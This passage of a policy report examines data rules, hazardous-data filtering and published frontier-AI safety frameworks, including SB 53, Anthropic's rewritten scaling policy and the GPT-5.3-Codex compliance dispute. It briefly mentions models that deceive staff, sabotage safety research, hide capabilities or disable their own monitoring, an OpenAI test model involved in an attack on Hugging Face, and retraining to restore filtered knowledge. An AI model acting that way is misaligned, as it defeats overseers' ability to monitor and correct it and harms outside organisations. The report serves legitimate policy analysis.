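Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a name or an opinion on a public page is still personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis to collect it. Developers cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, so they rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to show that they have a lawful purpose, that they need the data for it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose.

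In May 2024 the Dutch regulator said that scraping by private organisations was almost always illegal. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, accepted that legitimate interest could be a legal basis for AI training in some cases. It suggested that developers strengthen their case by not scraping sensitive sources or sites whose robots.txt files disallow it. The UK regulator regards legitimate interest as the only workable legal basis, and expects developers to justify scraping rather than getting data in other ways.

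The Board also said that regulators may order a company to erase unlawfully collected data or even the model trained on it. No other layer offers such a strong remedy, but it is hard to use against a company outside Europe. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for scraping photographs of faces, the American company called the decision unenforceable.

### How far crawlers obey

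In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined robots.txt files and terms of service at about 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used training collections. In one of these collections, C4, the share of tokens that robots.txt restricted for AI crawlers grew from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than 5% in April 2024. Among tokens from C4's most actively maintained sites, it grew to more than a quarter. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Many sites' terms therefore forbade crawling that their robots.txt files still allowed, and crawlers normally read only robots.txt.

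*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the rules on a university's websites and tracking 130 self-identified bots in the server logs for 40 days. The rules ranged from a request to slow down to a complete ban. Under the ban, a bot's compliance score was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt itself, so a bot that read the file and then opened three pages scored 0.25. Compliance fell as the rules grew stricter. Crawlers for search-engine marketing complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. But AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. Some of their apparent compliance may be coincidental, since a bot that already visits slowly complies with a request to slow down even if it never reads it.

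Other evidence comes from companies that sell protection against scraping. TollBit, which runs a paid-crawling service, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. In August 2025 Cloudflare described a test in which it created new websites, refused all bots and asked Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity answered in detail, and Cloudflare traced the visits to disguised browsers with changing network addresses. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

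These findings suggest that large developers' declared crawlers obey limits on scraping more often than not. The studies cannot measure scrapers that pass for human readers, so overall compliance is probably lower than the findings suggest.

### The cost to researchers, archives and small developers

Large developers can pay for data they are no longer allowed to scrape. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. If every site charged one cent a page and a page held 1,000 tokens, 10 trillion tokens would cost $100 million, about seven times the estimated cost of a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers that scraped the web before the restrictions spread would not have to pay for the copies they already have.

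The free material that remains may also get worse. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Among misinformation sites, the share was 9.1%. A university that can't afford licences is left with material that contains a larger share of misinformation.

Archives lose access to websites because AI companies can copy the archived pages. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages, from saving most of its site. Reddit said AI companies had been taking its posts from the archive. Historians and journalists who had nothing to do with AI training lost the record of later discussions.

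A small publisher that blocks a crawler to keep its work out of AI training may also disappear from search results, because some crawlers serve several purposes. Such bots generate more than a third of the crawler traffic that Cloudflare classifies, according to *terms.txt* (2026). A signal that separates training from search and archiving would let a site refuse only training, but a publisher that doubts AI companies will obey it still has a reason to block the archive too.

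## Whether data rules reduce catastrophic risk

Copyright law and limits on scraping protect authors, publishers and website owners. Some people who fear advanced AI hope these rules will also delay it. They reason that a developer needs an enormous amount of human writing to train a model, so if the law makes that writing scarce or expensive, dangerous capabilities will arrive later. Researchers and legislators would then have more time to prepare.

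### Who wants to use data as a brake

An early version of the argument, the forum post *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, dates from the time of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. It proposes paying for artists' lawsuits against OpenAI, as the investor Peter Thiel paid for the suit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker, because good lawyers would make it more likely that a court required developers to license their data. Most replies were sceptical. One commenter expected such a rule to favour giant companies, which can buy or create data, and countries with little respect for the law. Another thought that anyone who wanted to ban these models should campaign for that openly.

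Others would use a tax. The idea of taxing data is at least 15 years old, according to a lecture published as Marquette University's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025). Sammet and Wale (2023), in *Data Taxation*, designed a version meant to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence. Leaving aside a tax-free allowance and a credit for tax due on earlier versions of a model, their formula is:

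tax = parameters × bytes of training data × rate

They set the rate so that the charge for ChatGPT, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would be $1 billion. The charge for a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents.

The amount of tax owed depends heavily on what counts as training data. For GPT-3, the model behind those figures, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of crawled text but kept only about 570 gigabytes after filtering. The tax on the filtered text alone would be about $13 million. Parameters multiplied by data is also the core of the formula for training compute, so this is in effect a compute tax. A government could collect it more easily by counting chips and hours.

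A commenter on the proposal raised a deeper objection. A carbon tax makes sense because a thousand drivers do a thousand times as much harm as one, but with AI, the first company to reach a new capability creates most of the new danger, and those that copy it later add less. The commenter would prefer that companies need permission from an international body before they train a model near or above the current best.

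Authors and artists mostly want payment for their work and control over its use, rather than a lower risk of catastrophe. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) describes a campaign for licences and a right to opt out of training. The campaigners present licensing as good for the industry, saying that unlicensed copying threatens America's lead in AI. A novelist who sues and receives a fair fee has got what she wanted, even if the model trained on her book is dangerous. People who want slower AI could support her lawsuit, but they would lose her as an ally when she settled.

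The claim that copyright could seriously slow AI also comes from people who want developers to have more freedom to copy. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls copyright suits "an existential threat" to the leading American labs. CEPA's *Copyright AI just wants to learn fair enough* warns that a shortage of data could hold back performance. People who want looser rules have a reason to make the effect sound large.

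### How scarce text is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the supply. A later revision of their paper put the text on the indexed web in 2024 at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They thought that only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training, but that developers could use the same text several times. With both adjustments, the effective stock was about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion, and training sets were growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. A rough calculation gives:

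years until developers use the whole stock = log (400 ÷ 15) ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 3.8

Their fuller model gave a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032.

The same method shows how much difference legal restrictions could make. If they remove part of the stock, the text runs out sooner by:

years = log (1 ÷ share left) ÷ log 2.4

Terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of the text in the C4 collection. If the same were true of the whole web and developers obeyed all such terms, they would run out of usable text about eight months earlier. Obeying only the robots.txt files, which restrict a little over 5% of C4, would bring the date forward by about three weeks. The law would have to remove 90% of usable text to bring it forward by 2.6 years. The restricted sites tend to be the better ones, which makes the loss somewhat greater than these figures suggest, but developers already hold copies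 of much of the restricted text, which reduces it.

Running out of human text would stop progress only if nothing could replace it. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find substitutes, with synthetic data, which models generate, among the most promising. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year. Training repeatedly on such output can make a model's writing more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where software can check the answer. For example, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without training on human games.

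Developers have since used reinforcement learning to apply this approach to language models. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that an experimental model, R1-Zero, had raised its score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% without imitating human-written solutions. Instead, a program checked its final answers. R1-Zero still started from DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned from ordinary text, so this method reduces but does not remove the need for more human writing.

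A commenter under *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines* predicted that copyright suits would speed AI up very slightly by making simulated data a higher priority. Developers have moved towards simulated data, but they had a good reason to do so without any lawsuits, because it gave them better models. In the discussion of licensing, another commenter worried that scarce data would favour agents trained mainly by trial and error, which seemed more dangerous than models trained to predict text. If so, a data shortage could both delay AI and make it riskier.

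The substitutes also work better for some dangerous abilities than for others. Software can check whether an attack on a test computer succeeded, so a developer needs few human examples to train a model to hack. Laboratory biology has no such quick check, and a model depends more on what people have written about it. But many biology papers carry licences that permit reuse, publishers can sell access to the rest, and copyright doesn't protect facts. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that a slowdown measure should act on the part of the technology where the risk arises. Copyright is a poor choice by that standard, because the novels, song lyrics and news articles in the leading lawsuits have little to do with hacking or biology.

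### What the rules cost a large developer

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the largest known bill for training data. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if its recent sales continued. At that rate, the settlement costs:

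1.5 ÷ 65 × 365 ≈ 8 days of revenue

This comparison makes the settlement look like a smaller burden than it was. The $65 billion figure is unaudited, doesn't measure profit, and dates from long after Anthropic agreed to settle in September 2025. At that time the company claimed a run rate of just over $5 billion, so the settlement was worth almost 110 days of revenue, though Anthropic still went on to train larger models.

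Regular licence fees would also cause only a short delay. At one cent a page, 10 trillion tokens would cost $100 million, as estimated earlier. A developer with $1 billion for a training run could then buy 10% less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, they would make up the difference in about five weeks. The developer might also raise another $100 million.

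Losing at trial could have a much larger effect. The highest damages the law allows for the books in the Anthropic case are $72 billion, more than a year of the company's revenue even at the 2026 rate. A judgment of that size might have bankrupted Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google would have continued. Copyright can therefore badly damage one company while barely affecting when somebody builds a dangerous model.

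### Smaller developers, other countries and secrecy

EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that private licensing deals strengthen the richest and earliest companies at the expense of small developers, researchers and non-profits. Copyhype (2025), a blog that defends copyright, replies that this argument is wrong about what causes concentration in AI. Copyhype is right about the largest models, and EFF is right about smaller ones. An extra $100 million for text would not determine who can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, because the chips already cost more than that. For a run a tenth of that size, the text would be by far the largest expense. Expensive data would therefore mainly exclude developers below the frontier. Regulators would have fewer companies to supervise, but those with the most capable models would remain.

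Developers could also train abroad. Japan, for example, allows copying for data analysis in most cases, and a strict rule in one country may simply help developers in another. The EU's opt-out duty is meant to prevent this, but few other countries have an equivalent. It is unclear how many developers would move, since the supply of electricity and chips probably matters more to their choice of site.

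Fear of lawsuits also harms safety more directly. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, says that AI companies hide the details of pretraining partly because of copyright risk. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a company removed dangerous material from its training data. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting safety regulators inspect training records in confidence and barring them from sharing the records with copyright plaintiffs.

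### Records and orders to delete a model

Data rules can help with catastrophic risk in less direct ways. A developer that expects questions from courts or the AI Office has to keep records of its training data. If its model later gave useful help with a weapon, investigators could use those records to find out where the knowledge came from and whether the company had ignored a warning. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand. This documentation is better suited to such an investigation than the public summary because it covers where the data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it.

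Copyright cases could also establish that a court may order a company to destroy a model. Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* describes a suit in which the plaintiffs sought the destruction of Nvidia's NeMo Megatron model. Because Nvidia had made the model open, such an order would have forced other developers who had built on it to destroy their products too or face liability.

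In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission set a small precedent outside copyright when it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures. But such orders depend on how the company got its data. If a developer had licensed all its training data, a copyright court would have no reason to order its model deleted, whatever the model could do. An order might also come years after the model's release.

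### Keeping hazardous material out of training

A law could target the harm directly by requiring developers to remove material useful for biological or chemical weapons before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filtering works. They trained several versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one version on unfiltered data. For the others, software searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology and let about 92% of documents through.

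The strictest filter removed all of the remaining 8%. A milder filter also removed every flagged document for most of training, but in the final stage it passed them to a small classifier, which kept about half. The classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The researchers measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also tried a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance in that format. Their general knowledge did not suffer.

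O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. Existing safeguards, which developers usually add after pretraining, fail after at most several hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. This resistance is especially useful for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them. An attacker with enough computers for a short retraining run could probably manage a longer one, but O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get.

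Filtering leaves a large gap, because the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. An AI agent with web access can search for such passages on its own, although a person with a search engine could do the same. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but much less well for general tendencies, such as a willingness to obey harmful requests.

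The experiment was also small. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/4,000 of the American threshold. Nobody knows whether a frontier model could work out the missing facts from the rest of biology. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* warns that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution.

Anthropic got a weaker result in its own experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the highest-scoring ones and trained pairs of models, with and without the filter, on equal numbers of documents. The filter lowered the score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Since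 guessing gives 25%, the company describes this as a 33% reduction:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Two thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained. Adding a second classifier to the filter slightly raised the hazardous score, even though that classifier was the most accurate on the researchers' artificial test documents. An auditor who checked only a filter's accuracy on sample documents could approve one that does nothing, so auditors would need to test the trained model too. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring the knowledge back.

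The two studies used different filters, models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. With either approach, a narrow filter may leave in enough chemistry and biology for a capable model to infer what was removed, while a broad one makes the model less useful for medicine.

Tiered access could reduce this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model and then connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users, such as registered biologists. This works only if the company keeps the model's weights private. Some biosecurity researchers also propose controlling data at its source. Most biological data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the small part that would help most in making a pathogen more dangerous. These controls would work best for new data, because nobody can take back what laboratories have already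 published.

Controls on data would also cover specialised models that frontier laws miss. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The institute chose to leave the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters, so training it took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the American threshold. The frontier laws would not have stopped the institute from including those viral genomes.

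No frontier AI law in force requires even the largest developers to filter out this material. California's act makes them describe how they reduce catastrophic risk but lets them choose their methods. The EU AI Act requires developers to record how they filtered their data, and the Code of Practice lists filtering as one possible safeguard. China comes closest, with a national standard under which providers of public AI services should reject sources with more than 5% illegal or harmful content and filter the rest. However, its list of harms deals mainly with politics, discrimination, and personal and commercial rights.

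Some companies filter training data voluntarily. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune, the company removed harmful content from pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had published precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

### The five questions applied to data rules

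| Question | Copyright duties | Limits on scraping | A duty to filter hazardous material (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule cover? | In the EU, all providers of general-purpose models | Anyone who runs a crawler, if a court or regulator can reach them | Could include small models and specialised biological ones |
| When does it apply? | From data collection onward, though rulings come years later | During collection, with little effect on older copies | Before pretraining |
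| What conduct does it change? | Which works a developer copies, pays for and discloses | Which sites it visits and how | What the model can learn about weapons |
| Who checks? | The AI Office and rightsholders | Website owners, their security companies and privacy regulators | An auditor would have to examine both the filter and the model |
| Who can compel correction in time? | The Commission and courts, but over copying, whatever the danger | Courts and privacy regulators, usually after the copying | A regulator with power to delay training or release |

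A filtering duty makes most sense for developers that plan to publish a model's weights. The statute would not have to include the list of forbidden material, which could guide an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text they had filtered out, for a similar reason. A regulator could give developers the list in confidence and have an auditor try to restore the missing knowledge to the model before release. If the auditor succeeded with few resources, the developer would have to improve the filter and retrain the model, or keep the weights on its own servers.

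## Published safety plans and model reports

California lets developers decide whether to filter hazardous material out of their training data, and leaves most other safeguards to them too. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but they choose what to promise in it. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, which lets outsiders compare those promises with what the company did.

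### What a plan has to contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover. The developer must define capability thresholds, which are abilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous, and describe how it tests for them. It must also explain which safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The other seven subjects are outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, responses to incidents, recognised standards, updates to the framework, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

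California's act sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, just as New York's duty to protect model weights sets none. A company could promise extra safeguards only for a model that can design and release a new pathogen without human help. Its plan would probably comply, even though a much weaker model might help a novice produce a known pathogen.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The report must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.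 The act does not require a report for a model that stays inside the company, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who decides whether a plan is good enough

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's list, but because it asks for detail, the state has a better argument against a vague plan.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers, set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and promise to continue with a model only if it meets those criteria. They send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a framework outline with similar headings, including one for estimates of when the developer will reach higher risk tiers.

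The developers that accepted this chapter in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as xAI, which signed no other chapter. Meta did not sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Companies that have not signed must still assess and reduce systemic risk under the AI Act, but they have to show the Commission in some other way that they do so.

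The FRONTIER Act would require an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, about six months after the requirements are due. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Under Secretary decide how strict the requirements are, so they could include demanding tests or do little more than repeat the act's list of subjects. That list lacks SB 53's separate item on applying safeguards after a model reaches a threshold, although the FRONTIER Act's definition of a framework includes reducing risk. The regulations should add that item.

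| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a plan | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Developers in the upper two tiers |
| Who sets the standard | The developer | The developer, with the AI Office able to challenge it | The Under Secretary sets a minimum |
| Who reads the plan | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary gets unredacted copies |
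| What happens when the plan changes | The developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | The developer informs the AI Office | The developer publishes its reasons within 30 days, and the plan must still meet the minimum |

Under the bill, only very large developers would have an outside body judge whether their plans are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that other large developers would need certification only that they had followed the framework they chose.

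SB 53 is stricter about false statements than the FRONTIER Act. It forbids frontier developers from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, whether in a report, an interview or a blog post. The FRONTIER Act forbids only knowingly false statements in transparency reports. Both make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### One threshold from test to report

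Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known kinds. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses SB 53 and other laws, also covers these weapons.

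Anthropic starts with tests of biological knowledge that staff can run quickly. According to Anthropic (2026), its models now pass most of these tests, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing them does not prove the risk is high either, so the company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more capable models are available by the time a study ends.

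Given this uncertainty, Anthropic chose to act as if a model might have reached the threshold. In May 2025 it activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for the relevant models. Smaller programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and has tightened security for its model weights.

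Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must state whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after the safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission.

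Outsiders can follow this reasoning and dispute it, which they couldn't do if Anthropic published only its conclusion. But nobody outside the company has to agree before it releases the model. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers models that could dramatically speed up research and omits important information from its public version.

### When a company rewrites its own plan

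If the law enforces whatever a developer has written, the developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Even a company that takes catastrophic risk seriously can weaken a central promise, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. The new version drops that general commitment.

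Anthropic's main reason is competition. If it paused while rivals with weaker safeguards continued, those rivals would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected, and uncertain test results made it difficult to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had also put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

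A single company may also be unable to implement some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

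The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If the company has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every leading competitor can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But the policy does not commit Anthropic to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. A later revision makes clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

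Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. Karnofsky is right about the text, but a promise that lapses when competitors break theirs gives the public little protection in a race. Anthropic's reasoning supports a common legal minimum, since obeying a rule that binds every developer puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. The policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are adequate.

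Smaller changes can matter too. The version history from Anthropic (2026) shows that the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 safeguards. The standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company itself disclosed the delay, and it gave the plausible explanation that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

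Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy did not breach SB 53 because the policy is voluntary, but the act would let a company make the same kind of change to its legally required framework. Before the act took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Companies can still abandon them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers need some freedom to correct mistakes and replace poor tests, but a legislature could let them strengthen a plan immediately and require, say, 60 days' public notice before they weaken one.

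### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the act took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also classed it as High in biology, but not in AI self-improvement.

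The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

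OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it.

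The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the company published it together with the model, so nobody had time to challenge it before the release. A framework does very little to restrain a company that can settle unclear wording in its own favour on release day.

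SB 53's good-faith exception gives OpenAI only limited protection here. It covers misleading statements, but the act separately penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. Even if OpenAI had honestly misread its framework, a court would have to decide what it required. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the framework's wording before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

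In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the allegation has followed. The office later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and for unfair or fraudulent business practices over the attack. The state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). California does not have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework to win on these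 grounds.

### Summaries of internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, because details of a company's weaknesses could help an attacker.

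The state could learn of a model's risks from these summaries months before the model is released. But the act requires the office to review only reports of critical safety incidents, not these summaries. It also gives the office no explicit power to demand the full assessment behind a summary. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring the Under Secretary to review what large developers submit. Developers would also need the Under Secretary's agreement to submit on any schedule other than a quarterly one.

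Quarterly summaries are also slow. If a developer starts using a powerful new model the day after sending one, the state may not hear about it for three months. A company might also argue that running a model in a test is not "internal use". The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, and OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants a duty to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, as well as stronger protection against models that evade internal security controls. These additions would be useful, because a developer can have an excellent written plan and still fail to monitor its tests.

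### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its plan. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. It also protects reports that the company has broken the act. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. These protections do not cover disclosure to journalists.

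Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in the report. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can grant temporary relief before trial, and an appeal does not suspend that relief.

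The main weakness is that "covered employee" includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose an engineer who maintains the company's computers notices that a model has been disabling its own monitoring. If handling such risks is not part of her job, these protections do not apply to her. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of law, but the danger she has noticed may not break any law. Extending the section to all employees and contractors would add little burden and cover the people most likely to notice something by accident.

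Illinois's act has a whistleblower section of its own, but New York's does not. The June draft of the federal bill included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's section on transparency and reporting contains none. Obernolte has backed a separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause does not list whistleblower protection, so California's protection would probably survive. But it could become much less useful. If federal law displaced SB 53's duties on frameworks and reports, an employee could no longer rely on a breach of those duties and would have to show reasonable cause to believe there was a substantial danger, which is much harder to establish than a missing report.

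### How outsiders grade the plans

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which independent experts grade companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the winter 2025 edition, they graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received a D or D−. None of the eight scored higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities.

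*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit for acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

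In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a developer with excellent but secret security could score zero. The attack on Hugging Face later showed that OpenAI's testing environment was not secure, despite the company's high score.

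All three studies were done before SB 53 took effect and mostly measure voluntary practice. Repeating them with the same criteria would show whether the plans have improved under the law, but not whether better plans make catastrophes less likely.

### Whether publication changes conduct

Anthropic says it built better classifiers against weapons misuse because its policy led staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. Mowshowitz, who criticized the rewrite, accepts both claims but calls the improvement in safeguards modest. Publication also made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute possible, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the model's system card within days of the release.

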